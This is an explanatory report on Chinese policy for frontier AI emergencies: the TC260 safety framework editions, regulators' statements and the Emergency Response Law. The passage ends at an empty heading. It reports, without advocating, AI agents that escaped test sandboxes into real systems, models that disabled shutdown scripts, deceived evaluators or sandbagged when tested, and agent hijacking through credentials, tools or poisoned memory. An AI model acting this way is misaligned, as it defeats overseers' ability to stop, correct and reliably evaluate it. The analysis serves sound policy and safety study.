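# Chinese Proposals for Frontier AI Emergency Response and Risk Information Sharing

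## What do Chinese policymakers mean by an AI emergency?

Since 2024, Chinese regulators, standards bodies, legal scholars and scientists have proposed ways to handle serious AI accidents and misuse. Some proposals deal with emergency response, which covers who must act, and how fast, when an AI system causes or threatens large-scale harm. Others deal with risk information sharing, or telling regulators, other developers or other states about flaws, threats and incidents. The hardest cases involve frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

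China already regulates AI closely, but mainly for content security, which means preventing AI services from producing or spreading information that Chinese rules class as illegal or harmful. The main question about the newer proposals is how far they go beyond this, which is harder to answer because officials have no settled definition of an AI emergency. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) infers from this that the authorities are thinking of catastrophes, which it defines as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. This is plausible, but the list covers areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", including network data security, so inclusion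 does not by itself imply mass casualties.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", protection from accidents, and "security", protection from deliberate attack, so translators have to choose between them. A 2025 national standard on generative AI was given an English title by its drafters that uses "security". CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the standard from a Georgetown University research centre, mostly uses "safety" because the translators judged that the text was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. Translations of President Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech on AI also differ. In the official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), he asks how to "ensure security" when algorithms take part in decisions. In another translation, Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial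 Intelligence Governance* (2026), he asks how to guarantee "safety".

The ambiguity has misled foreign readers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with municipal backing, published an English-language paper that tested Chinese and Western models for similar hazards but not for politically sensitive output. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, concluded that China cared about the same AI safety risks as his own side. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media, objected that the Communist Party's own definitions of "safety" make up a substantial part of Chinese regulators' tests for models.

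The term *anquan* covers at least four concerns. Content security is at stake when a chatbot tells a user about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Cybersecurity is the protection of networks, systems and data. An attacker breaches it by, for example, hijacking an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) and using it to enter a company's network. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable severe harm, whether or not anyone has used it yet. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, evaluated fifteen Chinese code-generation models and rated two of them high-risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of the institute's worries was how often non-professionals could obtain complete attack code.

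Loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese officials now cite an American incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In a public notice that Sinocism published in English, China's Ministry of State Security said the model "went rogue and escaped". The incident was also a cyberattack and depended on a dangerous capability, so the categories overlap in practice.

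### Who writes the rules, and how far they bind

Three bodies recur throughout. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content, data and AI services. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under CAC guidance and turns broad policy into specifications that companies can test against. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, monitors network incidents and coordinates responses. The bodies often work together. For example, CNCERT worked on the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guidance document, under the CAC's direction, according to a CAC announcement reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025).

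These bodies publish texts ranging from enforceable law to advice. The table lists the main types, from national legislation to scholars' proposals.

| Type of text | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding throughout the country | Cybersecurity Law, amended October 2025 |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, China's cabinet | Binding, but subordinate to laws | Network data security regulations of 2024 |
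| Department rule | CAC, ministries | Binding within the issuer's remit, subordinate to laws and regulations | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Emergency plan | Central or local authorities | Directs government bodies; reaches companies mainly through other laws | National emergency plan, February 2025 |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Compliance compulsory | Agent safety standard, in drafting |
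| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a rule or regulator relies on it | GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI |
| Practice guide | TC260 | Advisory | Emergency response guide for generative AI, September 2025 |
| Framework | TC260 with CNCERT | Advisory; steers later standards | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Expert draft | Scholars | None | Academic drafts of an AI law |

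China has no general AI law yet. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry bulletin from a national engineering centre, reports that on 31 July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on such a law. It also reports that the standards administration has approved a project to draft a mandatory standard on the safety of AI agents. Companies won't have to comply with it until the authorities issue the finished text.

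A text can matter to a company even if it isn't legally binding. GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, but it is meant to support the filing, testing and evaluation of generative AI services, and filing is compulsory for many of them. A developer that ignores the standard therefore risks failing a mandatory review. However, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's more stringent parts in an industry with intense competition and rapid model releases.

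### The content-centred baseline

Two of these texts form the core of China's current regime for generative AI. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023, providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Article 4 sets the criteria, which require providers to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly in business, respect individual rights, and be adequately transparent and reliable. GB/T 45654-2025 turns these aims into checks on training data, models and services, and lists 31 risks across the same fields. Zhang and colleagues, who want to build emergency preparedness on this base, concede that Chinese measures mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, likewise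 said in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance hours on political and social content.

The regime has nevertheless given the state a working means of keeping a model from the public. In 2023, Sheehan recalled, companies held back releases for three to six months while regulators finished the rules and handled the first approvals. Regulators could in principle use the same power to hold back a model with a dangerous capability, if they tested for one. The power would be less useful against a system that escapes during development, before the provider has applied to release it.

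### What leaders and regulators have said

On 25 April 2025, Xi chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. He told officials to "construct systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", according to the state media summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges", but the summary gives no examples, and most of it concerns chips, software, research and industrial use.

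Xi's remarks of January 2026 add little. On 20 January he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" in remarks to senior officials, according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). Ten days later he chaired a Politburo session on future industries. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi had warned of loss of control at a Politburo session that month. Published accounts of the session do not confirm this. In the bilingual text of CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks", and Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026) is just as brief on the subject. Xi may have said more at the session, since such readouts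 are summaries.

Xi's speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 requires less guesswork, because state media printed it in full. Xi repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that one purpose was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), includes the first phrase but not the second. This omission matters little, because the ministry cut the whole paragraph that contained the phrase. Most of the speech was about growth, open-source technology and help for developing countries.

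Regulators have moved unevenly in the same direction. In April 2026 Niu Yibing, a deputy head of the CAC, listed false information, personal data and ethics as the new problems that AI had brought, according to 黃's *網信辦：就《數字虛擬人信息服務管理辦法》公開徵求意見*. He was speaking at a conference on online civility, which partly explains the choice. In May the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), developers must improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, and users should keep the final say over decisions.

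The clearest official warning came on 1 September 2026 from Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau. She listed five risks: the inherent weaknesses of the technology, the leap in frontier models' abilities, the spread of agents, misuse, and foreign "technological hegemony". *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (孙, 2026) reports that she called for high vigilance against "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险). She cited recent safety evaluations in which agents had got around sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test them, and attacked real systems outside. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* quotes her in English as saying that, with agents, the danger was moving from "generating harmful content to taking autonomous actions". This is a notable admission from the CAC because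 its AI rules grew out of control over content.

Not everyone in the security apparatus shares Wang's ranking yet. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own list of six AI risks in the same month. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, the list begins with threats to political security such as deepfakes and mass-produced rumours, goes on to cyberattacks and leaks of secrets, and has no separate entry for loss of control, although Chen's ministry had warned the public about an AI escape.

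### The dispute over "loss of control"

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They use "loss of control" to describe an outcome they fear, in which a capable system pursues its own goals and resists correction, in the worst case permanently. Whether Chinese leaders mean the same thing is disputed.

The most hopeful reading comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) presents Xi's July speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. It also quotes a 2023 statement by China's ambassador to the United Nations that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The quotations are genuine, but a collection of encouraging statements cannot show how much they matter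 in Beijing compared with the many speeches about growth.

Arcesati is more doubtful. She notes that "controllable" (*kekong*) is an old word in Chinese AI policy that has variously meant political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She finds Xi's use of *shikong* new and interesting, and sees his mention of "inherent" risks as a possible sign of concern about flaws in model design. But she says it is "not immediately clear" that the leadership worries about alignment in the international sense. To her, an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggests a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum, gives more weight to how prominently the speech featured the risks, since earlier leaders' texts had mentioned safety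 only in a closing line. She sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" as Chinese models near the frontier, but leaves open whether it is strategic or opportunistic.

The alignment sense is easier to find below the top leadership. Since 2024, the Framework has included a scenario in which a future AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory linked the 2025 edition to humanity's long-term survival. The regulator has therefore published the idea, but only in advisory and explanatory texts. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded before the Shanghai speech, Sheehan said people involved in that edition had told him that the safety issues were on the agenda but that "we don't know what we think about it". He also thinks Beijing has been more sceptical than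 Washington about AI-assisted biological or chemical terrorism because it feels less threatened by foreign non-state groups. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official for China, rejected that explanation on the same programme, arguing that few governments plan for the worst case as obsessively as China's.

The official wording so far best fits a practical middle sense, in which an agent exceeds its authority, breaks out of its test environment or damages systems it should not touch. The May policy and Wang Lihong's examples both describe this. Emergency planners can treat such an agent much like a network intrusion, where operators detect it, cut it off and restore what it damaged. If a system copies itself and resists shutdown, nobody may be able to carry out those steps, so planners have to put most of their effort into the time before such a system exists.

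## What do the three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework propose?

TC260 has published an edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each edition covers many more kinds of risk than the content rules that Chinese regulators enforce. All three classify the risks, match them with technical countermeasures, and recommend governance measures for government, companies and users.

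The framework changed most on loss of control. In 2024 TC260 treated it as a future possibility, but by 2026 it cited models that had resisted shutdown and broken out of test environments. The framework is much vaguer about emergencies. Edition 1.0 sets no fixed deadline for reporting an incident and names no agency to receive the report, and edition 3.0's principle on emergency response is just as general.

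| | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Bodies named as drafters | TC260 | CNCERT and others, under CAC direction | TC260, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC technical centre and others |
| Families of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three, with separate headings for agents, robots and cyberattack |
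| Loss of control | A future ethical risk | A governing principle | A governing principle and a fault already seen in some models |
| Grading of risk | Proposed, with few details | By scenario, scale and level of intelligence | The same criteria, with five levels |

### Weapons, cyberattacks and a future loss of control in 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides AI risks into two families. Inherent risks come from the technology itself and include opaque models, biased algorithms, poisoned training data and flaws in computing infrastructure. Application risks come from how people use it and fall into four fields: cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. Content security is well represented among the application risks. The first cyberspace risk is false or illegal output that threatens, among other things, "ideological security". The cognitive risks include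 propaganda and "information cocoons", in which personalised services narrow what people see.

In the part on real-world risks, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. The worry is that an accurate answer, given privately to one person, could help that person kill many others.

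TC260 recommended that developers keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training sets, and that providers limit a service to what its users need and remove functions that people might abuse. It also recommended that the industry get better at tracing how customers end up using AI systems. These measures are meant to prevent misuse, but TC260 did not propose a test of whether a finished model could still help someone make a weapon. It recommended regular safety testing in general terms, without defining a dangerous capability at which a developer should stop.

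Version 1.0 lists an AI that copies itself and seeks power as the last of its ethical risks, after discrimination and changing attitudes to employment and childbearing. TC260 listed two countermeasures for ethical risks. The first is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. The second is to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other fields that affect public safety with efficient emergency controls. These controls might help an operator switch off a faulty system in a power station, but TC260 did not explain how they would work against an AI that was trying to avoid shutdown. Elsewhere in version 1.0, "loss of control" refers to ordinary engineering failures, such as a self-driving car malfunctioning after an attack.

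In the most ambitious clause of 1.0, TC260 proposed a register of AI systems that had reached a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity or that worked in specified sectors. These systems would need adequate safety protection from design and development through maintenance. A threshold based on capacity could cover a powerful model during development, before the existing filing rules apply. However, TC260 gave no figure for the threshold and did not say who would keep the register.

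### What 2.0 added

Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the editions in a state television interview republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). According to Wen, version 1.0 focused on inherent and application risks, while version 2.0 added derivative risks from AI's wider use, including effects on employment and ethics. Version 2.0 also added basic principles for trustworthy AI.

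For emergency planning, the more important addition in edition 2.0 was the principle of preventing loss of control. Edition 1.0 had four governing principles, on inclusiveness, agile governance, coordination and international cooperation, and none of them mentioned loss of control, which appeared at the end of a list of ethical concerns. Making it a principle meant it was supposed to guide the whole document. Given what people involved in 2.0 told Sheehan, though, the change did not necessarily reflect a settled view.

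Version 1.0 of the framework called for grading risk by features, functions and application scenarios. Version 2.0 explains how to grade risk by application scenario, scale of use and the system's level of intelligence. Under these criteria, a model that helps run a power grid would rank above the same model in a games company, and an agent that plans and acts would rank above a program that only answers questions.

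These criteria work best for products already in use. An unreleased frontier model has no public users and no fixed application, so its grade would depend almost entirely on how assessors measured its intelligence. Yet developers would want to discover a dangerous capability before release. The registration clause in 1.0 was cruder, but it would have applied to such a model more directly.

The other addition was closer attention to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In 1.0, TC260 had presented openness mainly as a remedy for China's dependence on foreign suppliers, and it wanted developers to share AI technology under open-source terms. Its main related worry was that a flaw in a foundation model would spread to products built on it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) explains the problem much more clearly. Users may remove, weaken or bypass an open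 model's safety mechanisms, and nobody can send a repair to every copy.

Open-weight models are a serious difficulty for any emergency plan. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user or suspend the service within minutes. Once people have downloaded the model, the company can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The problem matters especially in China because its developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models, as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* points out. TC260 also criticises closed models in the same paragraph of 3.0, and does not conclude that they are safer overall, because the developer designs the safety mechanisms alone and outsiders have difficulty auditing them.

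### Models that break out in 3.0

In the 2026 preface to 3.0, the drafters say that AI is moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", and that risks in cyberspace are spreading into the physical world. Wen dates the change to the end of 2025 and calls the result a structural shift in governance. He argues that earlier digital technology mostly copied things from the physical world into a virtual one, whereas an agent's actions in the virtual world can now have physical effects.

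TC260 therefore gave agents their own heading among the application risks. It describes four places where an agent can go wrong:

- **Identity and permissions.** An attacker steals the agent's credentials, or its owner gives it too much authority.
- **Planning.** The agent misunderstands its instructions, or someone hijacks its goal.
- **Tools.** The agent relies on a plug-in or outside service that an attacker has tampered with.
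- **Memory.** False information enters the agent's stored memory and distorts later decisions, or sensitive information leaks out of it.

Robots and other "embodied" AI systems have a separate heading. The risks there include injuries, damaged production lines and deceived sensors. TC260 also considers groups of machines, such as connected vehicles or warehouse robots, where loss of control over one unit could set off a chain of accidents and paralyse the whole system. Such accidents could kill people, although "loss of control" here has a fairly ordinary meaning.

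TC260 lists behaviour that departs from expectations among the inherent risks. It writes that a model pursuing a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation and get around safeguards. The model may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after an order to shut down. Some models in these reports recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores.

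TC260 does not name the models or their developers, although the last example closely resembles the OpenAI incident of July 2026. It also does not estimate how often such behaviour occurs outside tests. It concludes that this behaviour puts in doubt whether operators can control and interrupt a model and whether safety evaluations are valid. The doubt about evaluations affects the whole Chinese system of supervision, which relies heavily on testing models before release. If a model can recognise a test and hide an ability, a good result gives the regulator weaker evidence that the model is safe.

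The treatment of cyberattacks has changed in a similar way. Version 1.0 described people using AI to write malicious code or scan networks. Version 3.0 keeps this risk and adds that attackers can now give orders in ordinary language and that defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail. It also describes an agent with a legitimate task that forms the intention to attack by itself, carries out the attack and, in a severe case, causes a large cybersecurity incident without warning. A warning system that watches for hostile groups might miss such an attack because no person planned it.

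The preface to 3.0 also says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself recursively, with each advance speeding up the next, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. The opening principles call for active study of shared norms on "catastrophic risks". The list of interests to protect, which in 1.0 consisted of national security, the public interest and individual rights, also includes human survival and development in 3.0.

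According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a column on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, 3.0's list covers all the catastrophic risks that concern Americans and adds others, including threats to ideological security, cognitive warfare, information cocoons and the loss of cultural diversity. TC260 has therefore widened its idea of AI safety without giving up content security. The most notable clause, according to the column, classes foreign export controls as an inherent AI risk. The clause isn't new, because 1.0 contained nearly the same complaint about countries that disrupt the supply of chips and software.

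Most of the practical advice on agents is in an appendix to 3.0. According to an OhmyNews column, it advises operators to give each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk operations, and, when the agent is retired, cancel its credentials and end any remaining processes. The column compares managing an agent's whole life cycle in this way to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff.

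These measures could help a good deal in an emergency. Investigators could use an identity record to work out which agent acted and for whom, and an operator could cut the agent off from other systems by cancelling its credentials. The measures would help much less if the agent had obtained someone else's credentials or copied itself to a computer outside the operator's control. TC260 lists stolen credentials and unauthorised access to resources as risks, so the appendix can be only one layer of protection.

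### Who must act, when, and whom they must tell

Clause 5.7, the main emergency clause of version 1.0, combines risk information sharing with emergency response. TC260 wanted continuous tracking of vulnerabilities, defects, threats and incidents in both hardware and software. It proposed one mechanism for reporting and sharing information with developers and service providers, and another for emergencies, with written plans and drills. The outline is sensible, but the English version assigns these tasks to "we" throughout without identifying who that is.

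The table sets out the main emergency provisions of 1.0 and the corresponding principle in 3.0.

| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, clause 5.7: tracking | Not specified | None, since tracking is continuous | None | Not specified |
| 1.0, clause 5.7: sharing | Unnamed body, with developers and service providers | "Risks and threats", undefined | None | Not specified |
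| 1.0, clause 5.7: plans, drills and response | Not specified | Safety hazards, threats and events, undefined | "Timely" and "rapidly" | Not specified |
| 1.0, clause 6.2(h): incident reports | Service providers | An incident or vulnerability found in operation | "Promptly" | "Competent authorities" |
| 1.0, clause 6.3(i): return to manual methods | Users in key sectors | An accident | "Swiftly" | Not specified |
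| 3.0, principle 1.5: monitoring, warning and response | Not specified | Not specified | None | Not specified |

The clause on incident reports comes closest to a usable duty because it identifies who must report and what. Under 1.0, for example, a company that discovers a customer has used its chatbot to help make a chemical weapon should promptly inform the competent authorities. It could also end the customer's access, since TC260 advised providers to reserve that right in their contracts. But the company would have to work out for itself whether to call the CAC, the police or another ministry. TC260 also did not define "incident", so the company would have to decide whether a failed attempt counted as one.

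The advice is weaker for a model that escapes during development, because the reporting clause applies only to service providers and to systems in operation. The guidelines for developers in 1.0 include testing in sandboxes and writing detailed reports on safety problems, but not sending those reports outside the company. The sharing mechanism in clause 5.7 would have covered developers too if it had been built.

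Principle 1.5 of version 3.0, on preventing loss of control, calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Its wording is very close to Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 and his Shanghai speech of July 2026, which gives it political weight. The principle makes emergency response one of the Framework's stated aims but does not divide the work between the government and companies.

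When 3.0 came out, officials and experts gave some idea of how government and companies would divide responsibility. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, says that government departments will concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and evaluation. It says that companies carry the main responsibility and should improve their internal management and emergency procedures so that they can detect, locate and deal with problems, which makes them the first responders. The report gives no deadline for companies to act and does not say when the government should take over.

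In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that drafted 3.0, described a three-layer testing system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. He said that emergency tests should run through the whole process. Li did not say who could order an emergency test, but if regulators could do so when a new danger appears, they could check models already on the market for it without waiting for the next routine review.

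Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, another of the drafting bodies, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safety guardrails. A plan that relies on early detection will not work well until those tests exist.

Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance made the most concrete suggestion about information sharing, which was that industry bodies collect case studies and pass on incidents, official notices and other shareable knowledge to security companies and their customers. This would help a hospital or bank learn quickly from an attack on someone else. But the information would circulate among businesses, and only if someone judged it shareable. A developer that found a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model would have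 little commercial reason to disclose it.

### Who drafted the editions

Edition 1.0 names only TC260. For 2.0, the CAC's announcement gave CNCERT a prominent role, and *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) also mentions professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. The release notice for 3.0, reproduced in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says that TC260 organised the work under CAC guidance and names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, followed by unnamed research bodies and companies. OhmyNews puts the total at 26 institutions.

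The notice doesn't mention CNCERT, but this is thin evidence that influence has shifted from emergency responders to researchers. CNCERT may be among the unnamed participants, and writing an advisory document does not decide who handles real incidents. The CAC supervised both editions, so the change is more likely to have affected the drafting than the policy behind it.

A standards committee publishes the Framework, but state media tend to give it a higher status than it formally has. Lin wrote that the Chinese government had drafted 2.0, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) likewise says that the government issued 3.0, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan.

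Beijing also used 3.0 in diplomacy. The edition came out during an argument over warnings from American developers. A China Daily editorial that day dismissed the warnings as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered questions about them by pointing to the new edition. He said countries must promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). The timing suited Beijing, but TC260 probably did not write 3.0 as a reply to the Americans, since it had also released the two previous editions in September.

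Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently. Version 3.0 supports his first point, since its examples of models that deceive evaluators or resist shutdown would be familiar to Western safety researchers. The differences are in the surrounding material, including the passages on ideology and export controls.

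### How much weight the Framework carries

Companies are not legally required to follow the Framework. Wen accepts this, but argues in the interview that regulators can use it as a standard for judging a company's conduct, and that companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers. Lawyers already consult it when writing compliance advice. Mondaq's guide to AI agents, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, takes its definition of an agent partly from version 2.0 and partly from the OECD. The Framework can therefore influence how people interpret other rules.

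In October 2025 Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer made a stronger claim, that the Framework can be used to predict the standards that will follow it. Good evidence supports this. Clause 5.7 of version 1.0 called for emergency plans in September 2024, and a year later TC260 published the Response Guide, its practice guide on emergencies in generative AI services. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a governing principle in September 2025, and the May 2026 policy on agents addressed the same concern.

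The record on agents is less clear. When version 3.0 appeared with an appendix on managing agents, regulators had already issued that policy, and work on a mandatory safety standard had begun. OhmyNews adds that China had already published a technical document on agent identity. In this case, TC260 was partly collecting decisions that others had made. The Framework may therefore be a better guide to what Chinese regulators are currently working on than to what they will do next.

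Some proposals have also made no progress so far. Two years after TC260 suggested registering AI systems by their computing and reasoning capacity, the binding filing rules still depend on a service's public influence. Most of the proposals that advanced led to advisory guides or to standards still being drafted. Companies and regulators can reasonably treat a new entry in the Framework as a sign that officials take a risk seriously, but they could not rely on it in an emergency to compel a developer to report a dangerous model or shut it down. The authorities would need legislation to give them that power.

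## How does China's general emergency law apply to AI?

Some of that power already exists in the Emergency Response Law, China's general statute on disasters and crises. The legislature passed it in 2007 and revised it in June 2024, and the revision took effect on 1 November 2024. *June 2024*, an issue of a newsletter on China's legislature, explains that Covid-19 prompted the revision but that the changes apply to every kind of emergency (Changhao, 2024). The law mentions AI only once, in Article 56, as a tool that officials should use when they respond to disasters. Officials already use AI this way, and *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model* quotes one who calls a model named Jiu'an the "intelligent brain" of the national emergency command headquarters (Jiang, 2025).

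The law has no provisions on AI as a source of danger, but it defines a public emergency (*tufa shijian*, 突发事件) broadly. The English version, the NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), describes emergencies as events that occur "abruptly", "cause or may potentially cause serious social harm" and call for emergency measures. It divides them into four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents. Because potential harm is enough, an AI system that had escaped but not yet damaged anything could qualify if officials judged the threat serious.

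The first three classes have four levels of severity, from "especially serious" down to "common". The State Council or a department it designates sets the thresholds. Separate rules govern how public security incidents are graded.

### The four phases

The law divides emergency work into four phases. During prevention and preparedness, governments assess risks, register sources of danger, write plans and hold drills. During monitoring and early warning, they collect information and issue warnings on a scale from blue to red. During response and rescue, they contain the event and help its victims. During recovery and reconstruction, they restore services and investigate the causes. TC260 has since used the same phases in its advice on generative AI. Zhang and colleagues want to add frontier safety policies, under which developers commit in advance to safeguards, to the first two phases.

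The sequence suits AI reasonably well, but the law assumes that an emergency happens in a particular place. A local government issues a warning by declaring that a specific area has entered a warning period, and the county where an event occurs normally responds first. If a model runs in one province, belongs to a company in another and attacks computers in a third, there is no obvious county to respond first. Article 18 gives such cases to the next level of government up, which is the central government when several provinces are involved. If a foreign model harmed Chinese people abroad, Article 104 would also bring in the foreign ministry.

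### What officials can order

Officials can use most of their powers without a state of emergency. They gain some when they issue a warning and more when they launch an emergency response. A state of emergency is reserved for especially serious events that ordinary measures cannot control, and only the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress or the State Council can decide on one.

Several ordinary powers in the Emergency Response Law could matter in an AI crisis. After an accident or a public health incident, the government in charge may ban or restrict the use of equipment and facilities, and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse (Article 73). It could plausibly use this power to make a data centre stop running a model. It may also call on people with special expertise, requisition equipment in return for compensation, and demand information from companies.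 Engineers, computing capacity and a developer's activity logs would be useful in tracing an escaped AI agent. However, the law does not mention models or computing, so officials would be applying its general wording to a new kind of case.

Article 10 requires officials to choose measures in proportion to the harm and, where several would work, the one that best protects people's rights. Changhao calls the strengthened wording a "laudable" improvement but doubts that officials would follow it faithfully in a real emergency, given some of the drastic measures taken during the Covid years. An order for an AI company to shut down may therefore go further than the law allows.

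### What companies must do

Article 60 contains the most useful duty for AI. Anyone who discovers an emergency, or an abnormal situation that might lead to one, must immediately tell the local government, the competent department or a designated specialist body. This duty is wider than the advice in the Framework's first edition, which covered only reports by service providers about systems in operation. Under Article 60, a laboratory whose agent escaped during training would have to report the escape if it might cause serious social harm. If the laboratory called the wrong office, that office would have to pass the report on at once.

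It is less clear how the law applies when a developer finds a dangerous capability in a model still under its control, because the developer could argue that nothing abnormal has happened. Article 35 requires every organisation to check regularly for hazards and to report possible emergencies "according to regulations", but it leaves the details to other rules. The law requires only certain businesses to write detailed emergency plans. It lists mines, builders, handlers of dangerous materials, and operators of public transport and crowded venues, among others, but not AI developers.

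The fines are modest for a large technology company. Under Article 96, authorities can close a business, suspend or revoke its licences and fine it up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in the gravest cases. These sanctions apply when, for example, a company fails to remove a known hazard and a "relatively serious" or worse emergency follows. The article does not mention failure to report, so a company that did not report a near miss would face little risk of punishment under it, although other laws might still apply.

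Developers may also hesitate to share commercially sensitive details about their models. Article 83 requires agencies to keep information they get from private parties strictly confidential, but Changhao points out that the law sets no penalty for agencies that don't.

### One Plan, Three Systems

The law is part of a structure that officials call "One Plan, Three Systems" (*yi an san zhi*, 一案三制). The "plan" means emergency plans in general. The three "systems" are the organisations that manage emergencies, the procedures they follow and the laws that authorise them. According to an explanatory note from the Shenzhen government, the central leadership began building up emergency planning nationwide after the SARS epidemic of 2003.

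Government emergency plans come in three types. An overall plan sets out principles and the chain of command for all emergencies. A special plan covers one type of emergency that requires a response from several departments, and a departmental plan covers a single ministry's field. Companies and local communities also write their own plans.

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the current national overall plan in February 2025, the first new version in nearly twenty years. A Peking University newsletter treats the joint issuance as a mark of the plan's high rank. But the overall plan leaves many practical questions to the plans below it, which set the conditions for starting a national response, the duties of each agency and the detailed measures. An overall plan could therefore mention AI prominently and still give officials little to act on.

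### Did China list AI as a potential national disaster?

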